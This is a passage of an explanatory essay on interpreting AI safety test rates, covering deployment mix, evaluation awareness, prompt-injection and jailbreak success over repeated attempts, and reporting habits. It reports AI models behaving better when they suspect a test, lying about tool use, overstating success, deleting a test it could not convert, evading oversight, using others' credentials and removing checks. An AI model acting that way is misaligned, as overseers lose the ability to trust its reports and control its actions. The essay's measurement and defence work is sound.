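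Their mathematical analysis shows how the forecast can be too high or too low. Chance variation in the top ten scores tends to make it too high. If the tail bends, the forecast can be too low when the riskiest queries get worse faster than the line predicts, or too high when they get worse more slowly. Leaving out a kind of query makes it too low. Anthropic checked the tail's shape by comparing forecasts with results, but only for its own generated queries and over three orders of magnitude. Pernice and Aranguri make a similar assumption about a different curve and warn that it may not hold in other settings.

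To fix this, Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tune the model itself so that the line fitted to a small set of queries predicts the highest risks in a larger one. They block changes that would improve the forecast by making the model riskier. In a game where a model has to protect a password, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, so the typical error fell by a factor of about eight. On the toxic prompts, the median cut in squared error was only a factor of 3.3, so the typical error fell by less than half.

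Estimating rare failures also requires a very accurate grader. In the invoice example, each safe response has a weight of 2, so wrongly flagging just one of the 500 safe responses adds 0.2 percentage points to the estimate, which is 20 times the true failure rate. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their grading model makes mistakes, but they do not measure how these affect the estimates. Anthropic's key-word check is more predictable, though it would count an answer that names an ingredient only to warn against it. ARC avoided the problem by studying the output of a single token, which can be checked without judgement.

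A search for extreme scores can turn up outputs that don't have the problem the score is meant to measure. Many of the story-writing model's texts that Dorman and colleagues' readability formula rated hardest were nonsense, with one syllable repeated dozens of times. They were hard to read, but not in a way that would worry a publisher of children's books. A developer who searches for the outputs that a safety grader rates worst should expect some similar oddities, and would have to read those outputs before treating the estimate as a rate of real harm.

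Finally, the forecasts assume that attackers don't adapt. Anthropic's simulated attackers wrote their queries without seeing how the model responded to earlier ones. Real attackers can keep whatever seems to work, and results from reworded queries suggest how much this could help them. For one query about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was just under one in a million, but it was 19% for the worst of the query's 25 rewordings. Grok-3 wrote these as ordinary paraphrases, not as attacks.

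The model might also behave differently in deployment. ARC first became interested in the problem partly because a model might look for signs that it is in training and behave well only then. ARC proposes estimating the probability of a catastrophic action over a range of inputs wide enough to include anything the model might meet in deployment. Its experiments were far from testing this, since they used random strings of tokens and models with at most four layers.

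## Do the test cases resemble what the system meets in use?

Every estimate of a year's behaviour from a test result, including a forecast of rare failures, depends on the test having the same mix of work as the deployment. Most evaluation sets have a different mix. The people who build them choose the cases, and that choice determines how much each kind of work counts towards the published rate.

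If an agent does several kinds of work and fails on a share pₖ of its actions of kind k, its overall rate is a weighted average:

$$p=\sum_k w_k\,p_k$$

The weights wₖ add up to 1. In a test, wₖ is the share of cases that are of kind k, which the test's designers choose. In deployment, it is whatever share of the agent's work is of that kind. An agent that behaves identically on each kind of case in both settings can therefore have very different overall rates.

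### The same agent with a different mix of work

Suppose the office agent fails on 0.01% of ordinary actions, such as filing a document, and on 1% of hard ones, such as paying an invoice after the supplier has changed banks. A developer who tests it on equal numbers of each will measure a failure rate of 0.505%. If only one action in a thousand is hard in the customer's office, the rate there is about 0.011%, or 46 times lower. Over 73,000 actions, the customer should expect eight failures, rather than the 369 implied by the test rate.

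Now suppose the test left out long sessions. Actions late in a long session make up 2% of the agent's work, and 5% of them fail.

| Kind of action | Failure rate | Share of test | Share of use | Contribution to the rate in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.01% | 50% | 97.9% | 0.01% |
| Hard | 1% | 50% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Late in a long session | 5% | 0% | 2% | 0.1% |
| All | | 0.505% | | about 0.11% |

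The rate in use rises tenfold, to about 0.11%, or 81 failures a year. Nine in ten of those failures come from a kind of work with no test cases. The test result of 0.505% is still too high, but only because the test set included so many hard cases. Testing ordinary actions alone would have given a rate of 0.01%, which is 11 times too low.

A developer who knows the real mix of cases can reweight the results to match it, but this often shows how little the test established. Take the original result of 2 failures in 2,000, and suppose that half the cases were hard and both failures were among them. Hard cases then fail 0.2% of the time. If one action in a thousand is hard in use and ordinary actions never fail, the customer should expect one failure in about seven years. But almost all the weight now falls on ordinary actions, and the developer tested only 1,000 of those. Although none failed,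 by the rule of three up to 0.3% of ordinary actions could be unsafe, which would mean about 219 failures a year.

A test meant to estimate the rate in use would therefore divide its cases differently. For a fixed total, the estimate is most precise when the number of cases of each kind is proportional to

$$w_k\sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)}$$

with wₖ taken from use. With the rates in the table, 2,000 cases would divide into about 1,374 ordinary actions, 612 from late in long sessions and 14 hard ones. The developer has to guess the failure rates beforehand to work this out, and rough guesses will do. Such a test would be poor at finding out what goes wrong with hard invoices, which is one reason why developers keep building sets full of hard cases.

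Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In 1993 John Musa, a reliability engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, described a program's "operational profile", a list of the operations its users perform and the probability of each. If testers draw their cases in those proportions, the failure rate in the test estimates the failure rate in use.

The idea also applies to AI agents, but the list is harder to write. A telephone exchange performs a limited number of operations that its designers can list, whereas the office agent accepts any request that someone can type. The profile also depends on how capable the agent is, because people tend to give more capable agents longer and riskier jobs. A profile based on last year's requests may therefore be out of date once the new version is in use.

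### Replaying real conversations

A developer with a product already in use can sample real requests instead of working from the list. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, removes identifying information, and cuts each one off after a user message. The new model writes the next reply, and a grading model checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the results of a tool. The share of bad replies is the forecast for the new model. After release, OpenAI applies the same grading to real traffic to check the forecast.

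The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It compares the simulation with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", the sets of prompts in its system cards that had made earlier models misbehave. When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, and Challenging Prompts did so 54% of the time.

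Those percentages are 12 and 7 out of 13 cases. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremist content, where no model had given an unsafe reply in the test, so it couldn't predict a change. When the change was smaller than 1.5-fold, neither method did much better than chance, getting 8 and 9 of 14 cases right.

OpenAI registered its first set of forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. It then improved the simulation and registered a second set on April 20, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results from real use. The published forecasts are the second set. The first set was more accurate on average than rates estimated from Challenging Prompts, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13).

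Predicting the rate itself is harder than predicting a direction. Across the releases, the forecasts were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, and most were within a factor of two to five. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | Previous model, in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
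| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking is when a model uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. It happened 21 times as often as forecast, which over 73,000 replies means 26 incidents instead of about one. Five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were wrong by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

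A much simpler method is to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. The simulation was more accurate than this assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but no better on average. It did better where it was most needed, and was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories in which the rate changed by at least 1.5 times. Its average error, a factor of 1.75, is also small compared with the factor of 46 that the choice of cases produced for the office agent.

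To find out where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer, in simulation, conversations from its own period of use. The rates often differed from those in real use, which they would not have done if the simulation copied ChatGPT perfectly. This mismatch explains most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The change in what users asked mattered less than differences between the simulated and real systems, which OpenAI says it has since partly fixed.

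For a typical category, the rate in use also varied more from week to week under one model than it changed from one model to the next. Some of that variation probably comes from OpenAI's updates to the system prompt rather than from users. A single figure for the rate in use is therefore an average over particular weeks.

### What a replay leaves out

This study would not have covered the office agent, because OpenAI excluded business accounts, API traffic, its coding agent Codex and any conversation with an attached file. Each forecast also covers only one reply, so the method does not directly estimate the risk of failures that build up over a long run of actions.

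Tools are the main obstacle to realistic tests. A replayed agent can't be allowed to make real payments, so the test has to simulate the bank's responses. Nubank, a Brazilian bank, simulates its customer service agents before releasing them, and any tool that would change something returns a made-up response. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), which describes the system, acknowledges that the tools' real side effects therefore remain untested. The simulation still caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. Nubank uses evidence from real customers to decide whether to deploy.

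OpenAI tried a more elaborate substitute on about 120,000 Codex sessions by its own staff. A second model simulated the tools' responses, with access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services. Another model then tried to tell the real continuation of a session from a simulated one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked the extra material and 49.5% when it had all of it, which is about what guessing would produce. That is impressive for coding, where a snapshot of the files captures much of the agent's surroundings. In an office, the surroundings include people, such as suppliers who reply to emails, and a snapshot of files doesn't capture how they would respond.

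Only the developer has the conversations, which is a further problem for outsiders. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public set of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the method correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of cases. An outside auditor could learn something from public chats, though it is unclear whether chats with old OpenAI models would work as well for another company's models.

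Even a million replays have only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. The check against real traffic can also miss failures, because OpenAI used the same graders before and after release. Any lies that the graders overlooked would be missing from both the forecast and the result.

### When the model recognises the test

Even when test cases cover the same subjects as real work, a model may be able to tell that they are tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether each of a set of finished transcripts came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from standard evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The tests were often recognisable by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file named "solution.py". GPT-5.2 labelled the replayed conversations as tests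 about as often as it did real ones.

Being able to recognise a test is harmless if it doesn't change what the model does. Where it does, evaluation awareness works like another kind of case with the wrong weight. Suppose the office agent suspects a test in 80% of test cases but in only 10% of its real work, and that this is the only difference between the two:

| If it suspects a test, it fails on | If it doesn't, it fails on | Rate in the test | Rate in use | Failures in a year |
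| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.275% | 201 |
| 0.12% | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.03% | 22 |

For the same test result, the number of real failures can differ ninefold depending on whether an agent becomes more or less careful when it suspects it is being tested, and researchers have found both effects.

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained the o3 model to reason before acting about rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a restriction. According to Longterm Wiki, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of test runs. Over the same training, the share of runs in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2.3% to 4.5%, so some of the improvement might have come from the model getting better at spotting tests. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), from Apollo, explains that covert actions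 became more common when the researchers removed this awareness from the model's reasoning and rarer when they inserted it.

If both sets of figures describe the same runs, the awareness that the model put into words cannot explain very much of the fall. Even if every one of the 4.5% of runs in which it voiced awareness would otherwise have included a covert action, the rate after training would have been 4.9%, still well below 13%. This calculation leaves out any awareness that the model never mentioned. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) accordingly treats the result as a sign that gains from such training may partly reflect awareness, and describes the evidence on behaviour as a whole as mixed.

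*Value Leakage* (2026), which studies how models' own values bias their answers, reports a more direct experiment. The researchers added a sentence to each prompt saying it was part of an evaluation designed to test the model's behaviour. Measured bias fell sharply in almost every model. Here too, a recognisable test would make the models seem better than they are.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the reverse. They tested whether six OpenAI models heed warnings that they come across while working, and compared the results with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the test. According to Infobae, the real cases came from anonymised Codex records, and the gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of real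 ones.

The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to matter more than whether they noticed the test. Agents that correctly guessed that they should respect the warning did so 61.3% of the time. Others took the warning for a planted instruction and concluded that they should resist it, and only 22.8% of those runs succeeded. Developers train agents to ignore planted instructions, so these agents were applying a sensible rule to a warning it didn't cover. Hsu and Arnesen then varied the instructions. Telling the agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the right objective raised the success rate substantially and naming the wrong one lowered it.

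The experiment shows that a guess about the objective can change an agent's score, but it doesn't show that wrong guesses account for the whole gap of 10 to 37 points, because the test cases also differed from the real ones. Hsu and Arnesen matched them by the kind of decision involved, and they call the matching approximate. If warnings in real code are clearer or easier to obey than those in the test, the models would do better in real use even without any awareness of being tested. *A Framework for Eval Awareness*, a forum post, distinguishes this problem from awareness, since a model can be fully convinced that a test is real and still behave differently in deployment because the test was a poor copy of it. The results also cover only six models from one company and one kind of decision, which is a small basis for a general rule.

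Still, other work supports the importance of the perceived objective. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* tested Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, on requests from a safety benchmark. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated a request as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when its reasoning treated it as the user testing its boundaries. This could explain why studies of awareness disagree, since a model that aims to pass a test will behave well only if it has correctly guessed what counts as passing. Other experiments found that awareness had little effect of any kind. In one cited by *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), adding or removing explicit awareness changed the answers of open-weight reasoning models slightly at most.

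A model's suspicion that it is being tested could make the safety rate in its system card too high or too low. Anthropic's reviewers used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for awareness that it doesn't express. They judged that a suspicion of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's behavioural audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the system card gives little or no indication of whether those choices were better or worse than they would have been otherwise. Without that, the 43% figure gives a customer reason to trust the rate less but no way to correct it.

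### Fixed tests, real use and adversarial audits

OpenAI's December 2026 post *How we measure alignment* describes how the company combines evidence from fixed tests, observation of models during training and real work, and AI auditors that search for ways to make a model misbehave.

| Method | What it can show | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed tests | Whether a new model is better or worse on known failures | Failures that nobody has written a test for, and how often any failure occurs in use |
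| Observation of real work | How often monitors flag a behaviour among the tasks observed | Rare failures, unless observation goes on for a long time, and whatever the monitors overlook |
| Adversarial auditing | That a failure is possible, and whether the safeguards would catch it | How often the failure would occur without an auditor looking for it |

Only observation of real work produces a rate that weights situations by how often they arise in use, and those weights reflect the particular people observed. Much of OpenAI's evidence comes from its own researchers, whose work may not resemble a customer's. Safeguards also limit what can be observed. If a filter stops the office agent from making a suspicious payment, the records can't show what the agent would have done next.

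Outsiders can sometimes observe real use too. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, examined 8,600 sessions with coding agents, some from a public dataset and some from its own staff's work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports severe cases of evading oversight in around 2% of sessions, and severe cases of overstating success in another 2% or so. In one session, an agent said it had converted a set of tests after deleting one that it couldn't convert. These rates are per session, so they are not comparable with OpenAI's rates per reply, but they suggest that such behaviour is common enough to measure without a purpose-built test.

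Auditing does not give a failure rate. OpenAI's auditors can change the task, watch how the model responds and try again, with a large computing budget. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that were in their way and inventing records to replace lost ones without telling the user. If an auditor finds one such failure in 10,000 attempts, the failure rate is not 0.01%, because each attempt built on earlier ones and none was randomly sampled from real work. Auditing is still valuable because it can find failures that ordinary sampling would take years to reach.

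### Training against the test

When an audit reveals a failure that OpenAI's fixed tests missed, OpenAI confirms the failure and builds a new test from it. Developers then use such tests to check their fixes, which gradually changes what the score means.

Suppose all the office agent's failures come from 100 unusual situations. Each makes up one in 100,000 of its actions, and the agent always fails in it, so the overall failure rate is 0.1%. A random test of 2,000 actions will include about two of the 100. The developer trains the agent until it handles both correctly and runs the same test again. The measured rate drops from 0.1% to zero, while the true rate drops only to 0.098%. On 2,000 fresh cases, the agent would again fail about twice.

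The rule of three doesn't apply to the clean second run, because the developer has already made sure the agent passes these cases. Rerunning them, however many times, gives no information about the other 98 situations.

Training may instead teach the agent a general habit, such as checking any bank details that have changed, which could cover dozens of situations that weren't in the test. Results on the old cases can't show whether the agent has learned a general habit or memorised two answers. A developer can find out by setting some cases aside before training and using them only afterwards, though these cases also lose some of their value each time the developer adjusts the agent in response to its score on them.

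A model can also learn about a test without training on its cases. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that models fine-tuned on artificial documents about how evaluations are designed scored as safer on safety benchmarks, though they never mentioned that they might be in a test. Descriptions of well-known benchmarks are common on the internet, where developers collect training data, so a published test may become easier to pass even if every developer keeps the test cases out of training.

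Old tests can also stop detecting important changes. Neither GPT-5.2 nor GPT-5.4 gave any unsafe replies to OpenAI's set of challenging prompts about extremism. But in real use, the rate of extremist content rose from 0.8 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 4.6 with GPT-5.4.

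## What does the rate mean when someone is trying to cause the failure?

In ordinary use, a dangerous situation arises only as often as the work happens to produce it, but an attacker can create one on purpose. The office agent that always fails in 100 rare situations has a failure rate of 0.1% in ordinary work. Its failure rate is 100% against an attacker who knows one of those situations and can recreate it by email. If the attacker has to guess, the rate depends on how many guesses they get, how good the guesses are, and whether they learn from failed guesses.

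### Success within k attempts

The success rate per attempt is the share of all attempts that succeed. Success within k attempts is the chance that at least one of k attempts on the same target succeeds. A target might be one scenario in which the attacker wants the agent to make a particular payment. If attempts were independent and each had the same chance p of success, success within k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^k, the formula for lifetime risk. A 1% chance per attempt would then become about 60% over 90 attempts.

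Real targets differ in how easily they fail. If pᵢ is the chance that one attempt on target i succeeds, the success rate within k attempts over n targets is

$$S(k)=1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)^k$$

For a given average success rate per attempt, S(k) is highest when all the targets are equally weak. Variation between targets lowers S(k), because the weakest targets fail within the first few attempts, and repeating attempts on targets that never fail achieves nothing.

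The value of k that matters to a customer depends on what the attacker loses when an attempt fails. If the office agent reads every incoming email and nobody notices the failed attacks, an attacker can try hundreds of times. If the office blocks a sender after three suspicious messages, the attacker needs a new address for every three attempts.

### One attempt and many in Anthropic's system cards

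Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports results for one attempt and for 15 on a test of indirect prompt injection. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, by the security researcher Bruce Schneier (2026), quotes success rates of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15. The benchmark has 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios, which cover coding, tool use and operating a screen, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed. Gray Swan developed it with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. It replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models had almost reached the best possible score. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes that model as the company's most robust so far on the external benchmark.

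The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives a longer series of results for Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks. VentureBeat reports a test of Opus 4.6 in which the model operated a computer through its screen, without additional safeguards. The last column shows what each one-attempt rate would become over repeated attempts if every attempt had the same independent chance of success.

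| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | If attempts were independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | ~100% |

The measured rates are all lower than they would be if attempts were independent, and the gap is widest where there were many attempts. Rounding does not explain the gap, even for Opus 5, because a one-attempt rate of 0.15% would still give a rate of 2.2% within 15 independent attempts.

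A simple model fits the Opus 4.5 results closely. Suppose that 37% of targets never fail and that each attempt on the other 63% has a 7.5% chance of success. The success rates would then be 4.7% for one attempt, 34% within ten and 63% within 100. Someone who applied the one-attempt average of 4.7% to every target would underestimate the risk to the 63% and wrongly expect the other 37% to fail if the attacker kept trying.

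Targets in the resistant group might still fail if attacked more times. A target with a 1-in-10,000 chance of failing per attempt would usually survive 100 attempts, so we can't tell it apart from one that cannot fail using these results. An attacker who can automate the attempts may eventually make enough of them to tell the difference.

The two results for Opus 5 are too few to show how large the weak group is. The same kind of model estimates it at about 3% of targets, but because the results are rounded, it could be from 2% to 11%. The results would even fit 27 of the 28 scenarios never failing and the other letting through 5.6% of attacks. A customer whose office resembled that one scenario would face a 58% chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts, rather than the overall 2%. This is a good reason to look at results for specific tasks alongside the overall rate, which the AI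 centre at NIST, the US standards agency, found informative.

The kind of work and the safeguards also make a large difference for a single model. According to VentureBeat, Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attack attempts in a coding test, but in computer use the attack success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, so the computer-use test may have had only 14 scenarios. If so, the two results differ by only three scenarios.

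A published attack success rate may be per attempt even when the test gave the attacker many attempts. In a browser test, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment but reported the percentage of individual attacks that succeeded. For Opus 4.5, this was 8.0% for the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. The 1.4% doesn't show whether the successes were spread out or concentrated in one kind of website that the agent could avoid.

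Opus 5 did better still in the browser, where The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks across 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample, up to 2.3% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable, by the rule of three. The result also applies only to the attacker tested.

### A better attacker

*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a test of how much the attacker's skill matters. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models. It was looking for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as attacks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biological weapons.

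| Model | Found by 1,000 random attacks | Found by 500 expert-guided attacks | Cost of finding one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

Per attack, the expert-guided search found about 12 times as many universal jailbreaks as the random search on Grok and 26 times as many on Gemini. Anyone who ran only the random search would have greatly underestimated how vulnerable both models were.

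The cost of an attack may be a more useful measure than its success rate, because cost can be compared with what the attacker stands to gain. The costs for Fable and Sol are only lower limits, since the search found nothing. FAR.AI used publicly documented techniques and calls its standard "a floor, not a ceiling", so an attacker with a new technique could still succeed against a model that passes.

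Competitions bring in more skilled and varied attackers. In a 2025 contest organised by Gray Swan, nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attacks on agents built from 22 models. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reports that more than 62,000 of them succeeded, about 3.4%. Every agent failed at least once in every category of attack, which matters more than the average rate to a company that will face thousands of attacks.

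In a later contest with 464 participants, 13 models and 41 scenarios, Gray Swan used a stricter definition of success, counting an attack only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. An attack that got the office agent to pay a stranger would not count if the agent then mentioned the payment in its summary, even though the money might already be gone. Of 272,000 attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

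Many benchmarks replay a fixed collection of attacks, so they can't measure how much an attacker would learn from each refusal. Zou argues in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that such tests create a false sense of security. Learning raises the chance of success from one attempt to the next, but differences between targets can hide this effect. The measured curve of success over repeated attempts can therefore lie below the curve expected if attempts were independent, even when attackers are learning quickly.

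The rate also depends on which model the attacks were developed against. In an analysis of a competition with Gray Swan, NIST found that attacks developed against more robust models were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, but not the other way round. A benchmark built from attacks on less robust models may therefore make a robust model look nearly invulnerable. Testing the robust model properly requires developing attacks against that model itself, and doing so again when its developer changes the defences.

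Even a long record of failed attacks can therefore offer limited reassurance. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) discussed an agent running Opus 4.6 that had withstood 6,000 attempts to extract a secret. He thought developers' efforts were making these attacks much harder, but that 6,000 failures provided "no guarantees". He still advised against using such a system where an attack could cause irreversible damage. The rule of three would put the success rate below 0.05% per attempt, but that limit applies only to further attempts like those 6,000, not to attempts by a more skilled attacker.

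### How scoring and sampling change the result

The published success rate also depends on what counts as a success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three small open-weight models, using the same 50 harmful requests for each, and scored the results in three ways. A keyword check counted any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success. A trained classifier assigned each answer a risk score. The language model Qwen3-30B judged whether each answer was specific, convincing and not a refusal.

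One attack succeeded on 96.0% of requests according to the keyword check, 62.7% according to the classifier and 2.7% according to Qwen3. It ranked first of the eight attacks under the first two measures and last under Qwen3. The researchers read 50 final answers from one model and found that 31 only restated the request, without refusing it or providing anything that would have helped a criminal.

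Qwen3 was not always the strictest grader. For another attack, the classifier found no successes, while Qwen3 found a success rate of 37.3%. The study has no reliable human labels for the individual answers, so it can't show how often each grader was wrong.

Nguyen and colleagues also sent the 50 requests to Llama 2-7B without any attack. In the main test, the model answered each request once, and all three graders gave a success rate of 0%. When the model answered each request 100 times, the rate rose to 100% under the keyword check and 50% under Qwen3. A single refusal was therefore poor evidence that the model would refuse the same request again. But some of the extra answers were incoherent or off topic, so not all of the increase came from useful help with harmful requests.

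More samples also give the grader more chances to make a mistake. If a grader wrongly flags 0.5% of safe answers, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one of 100 safe answers 39% of the time. A perfectly safe model sampled 100 times per request would then appear to fail on 39% of requests.

The number of attempts can change which attack looks stronger. On one model, an attack led another by 32 percentage points under the original settings. After the researchers gave both attacks the same maximum number of answers and changed how one of them searched, the first attack trailed by 50 points. Because they made both changes at once, the reversal can't be attributed to the number of answers alone. The models in the study are small and mostly old, so it is better evidence about how to read a success rate than about how often current models fail.

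### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

In December 2026, Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares models on 17 safety benchmarks. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan says it funds these public evaluations independently and controls the findings. It developed 12 of its new benchmarks with Nvidia, which makes some of the models in the comparison. The prompt injection results show no obvious sign of favouritism, as an Nvidia model did worst.

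| Test | Lowest rate | Highest rate | What the percentage counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection | 2.3% (Gemini 4 Argon) | 94.3% (Nemotron 3.5 Super VL) | Chance that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds |
| Reward hacking | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | Rate of cheating across 25 scenarios |

The reward hacking test involves no attacker, so its 0.8% can't be added to the 2.3% for prompt injection or ranked against it.

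UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* says that the 15 attacks differ from one another. A rate of 2.3% within 15 attacks means that the average success rate per attack is at least 0.16%, the figure if all attacks have the same independent chance of success. The average could be as high as 2.3% if each target either always fails or never does. For Nemotron, the average is at least 17%.

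It's also risky to compare these results with earlier ones that allowed the same number of attempts. Opus 5's 2.0% in July would have put it ahead of Gemini 4 Argon, yet the tracker lists the Claude models behind Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 2.5%. Gray Swan may have changed the attacks or the setup, or left Opus 5 out. Its attack sets range from 1,130 attacks in the benchmark for Opus 5 to 1,810 in the one OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, warned that attackers are becoming more sophisticated, so even an accurate result will go out of date.

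Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the 2.3% as an attack success rate without mentioning the 15 attacks. A reader who took it as the chance that each attack succeeds, and assumed the attacks were independent, would calculate a 29% chance of compromise within 15 attacks, nearly 13 times the measured 2.3%.

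## How do reporting habits make a test score read as a promise?

Fakti.bg changed what 2.3% meant by leaving out the words "within 15 attacks". Developers' own reports also leave out information, usually by convention rather than to deceive. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) argues that a test result starts to have consequences when a system card turns it into a claim, for example about a model's capability or the risk that remains after release.

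In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends reading AI tests the way she learned to read biology papers, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. A person who can't name the capital of Laos may still pick Vientiane from a list of four cities. Similarly, a high multiple-choice score shows that a model can recognise the right answer, which is weaker evidence of knowledge than producing it unprompted.

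### Missing sample sizes and perfect scores

A percentage alone doesn't show how much of it could be chance. In a comparison of even-handedness on its Transparency Hub, a website that summarises its safety results, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged other points of view 41.4% of the time through the API, compared with 45.7% for Sonnet 5. The passage gives no sample size or interval alongside these figures. If each model gave 200 independent answers, two models with the same underlying rate would differ by at least this much nearly 40% of the time. With 2,000 answers each, they would do so less than 1% of the time.

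Reporting counts solves much of this problem. In a correction to the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic reports that it reran some problems after removing leaked answers, and that 8/11 were still correct. A reader can calculate a 95% interval of 39% to 94% from those two numbers, but not from "73%" alone. Dating corrections is also good practice. Anthropic added a dated correction to its Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 card in September 2025, after finding that it had printed wrong numbers for a coding test.

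An interval based on the number of cases can still be too narrow. Scale's *Smoothing Out LLM Variance for Reliable Enterprise Evals* reports that results from the same test of a student assistant, graded by language models, changed by as much as 10–15% from one day to the next. Scale, which sells evaluation services, points out that this much noise would hide a 5% improvement. It now combines the verdicts of three graders with differently worded instructions.

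Human graders disagree about what is unsafe, which adds a different kind of uncertainty. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* describes the usual practice of collecting three to five ratings per example and keeping the majority's answer. If 40% of people would call a reply unsafe, a panel of five will label it safe 68% of the time. The reply then counts the same in the published score as one that nobody objected to. The researchers found that capturing the range of opinion generally takes more than ten raters per example.

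Rounding can hide the remaining failures. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, gives the share of safe outputs to three decimal places, and several categories score 1.000. That figure covers any measured failure rate below 0.05%, so the office agent could still take up to about 36 unsafe actions a year. A perfect score can mislead even without rounding, as it did when OpenAI's prompts about extremism missed a rise in real use.

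Some percentages are hard to interpret because their definitions are complicated. According to cheema, the 43% reported for evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5.2 counts only transcripts that a judge scored 6 or more on a scale of 1 to 10. A transcript in which the model recognised a test but did nothing differently would score 5 at most, so it is left out. The share with any awareness could therefore be well above 43%.

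### Percent safe or percent unsafe

"99.9% safe" and "0.1% unsafe" describe the same result, but people may react to them differently. In an experiment by Levin and Gaeth (1988), people rated minced beef labelled "75% lean" more favourably than beef labelled "25% fat". The difference shrank once they had tasted it. Customers choosing an AI agent usually have less evidence of its quality than the tasters had, so the wording may influence them more.

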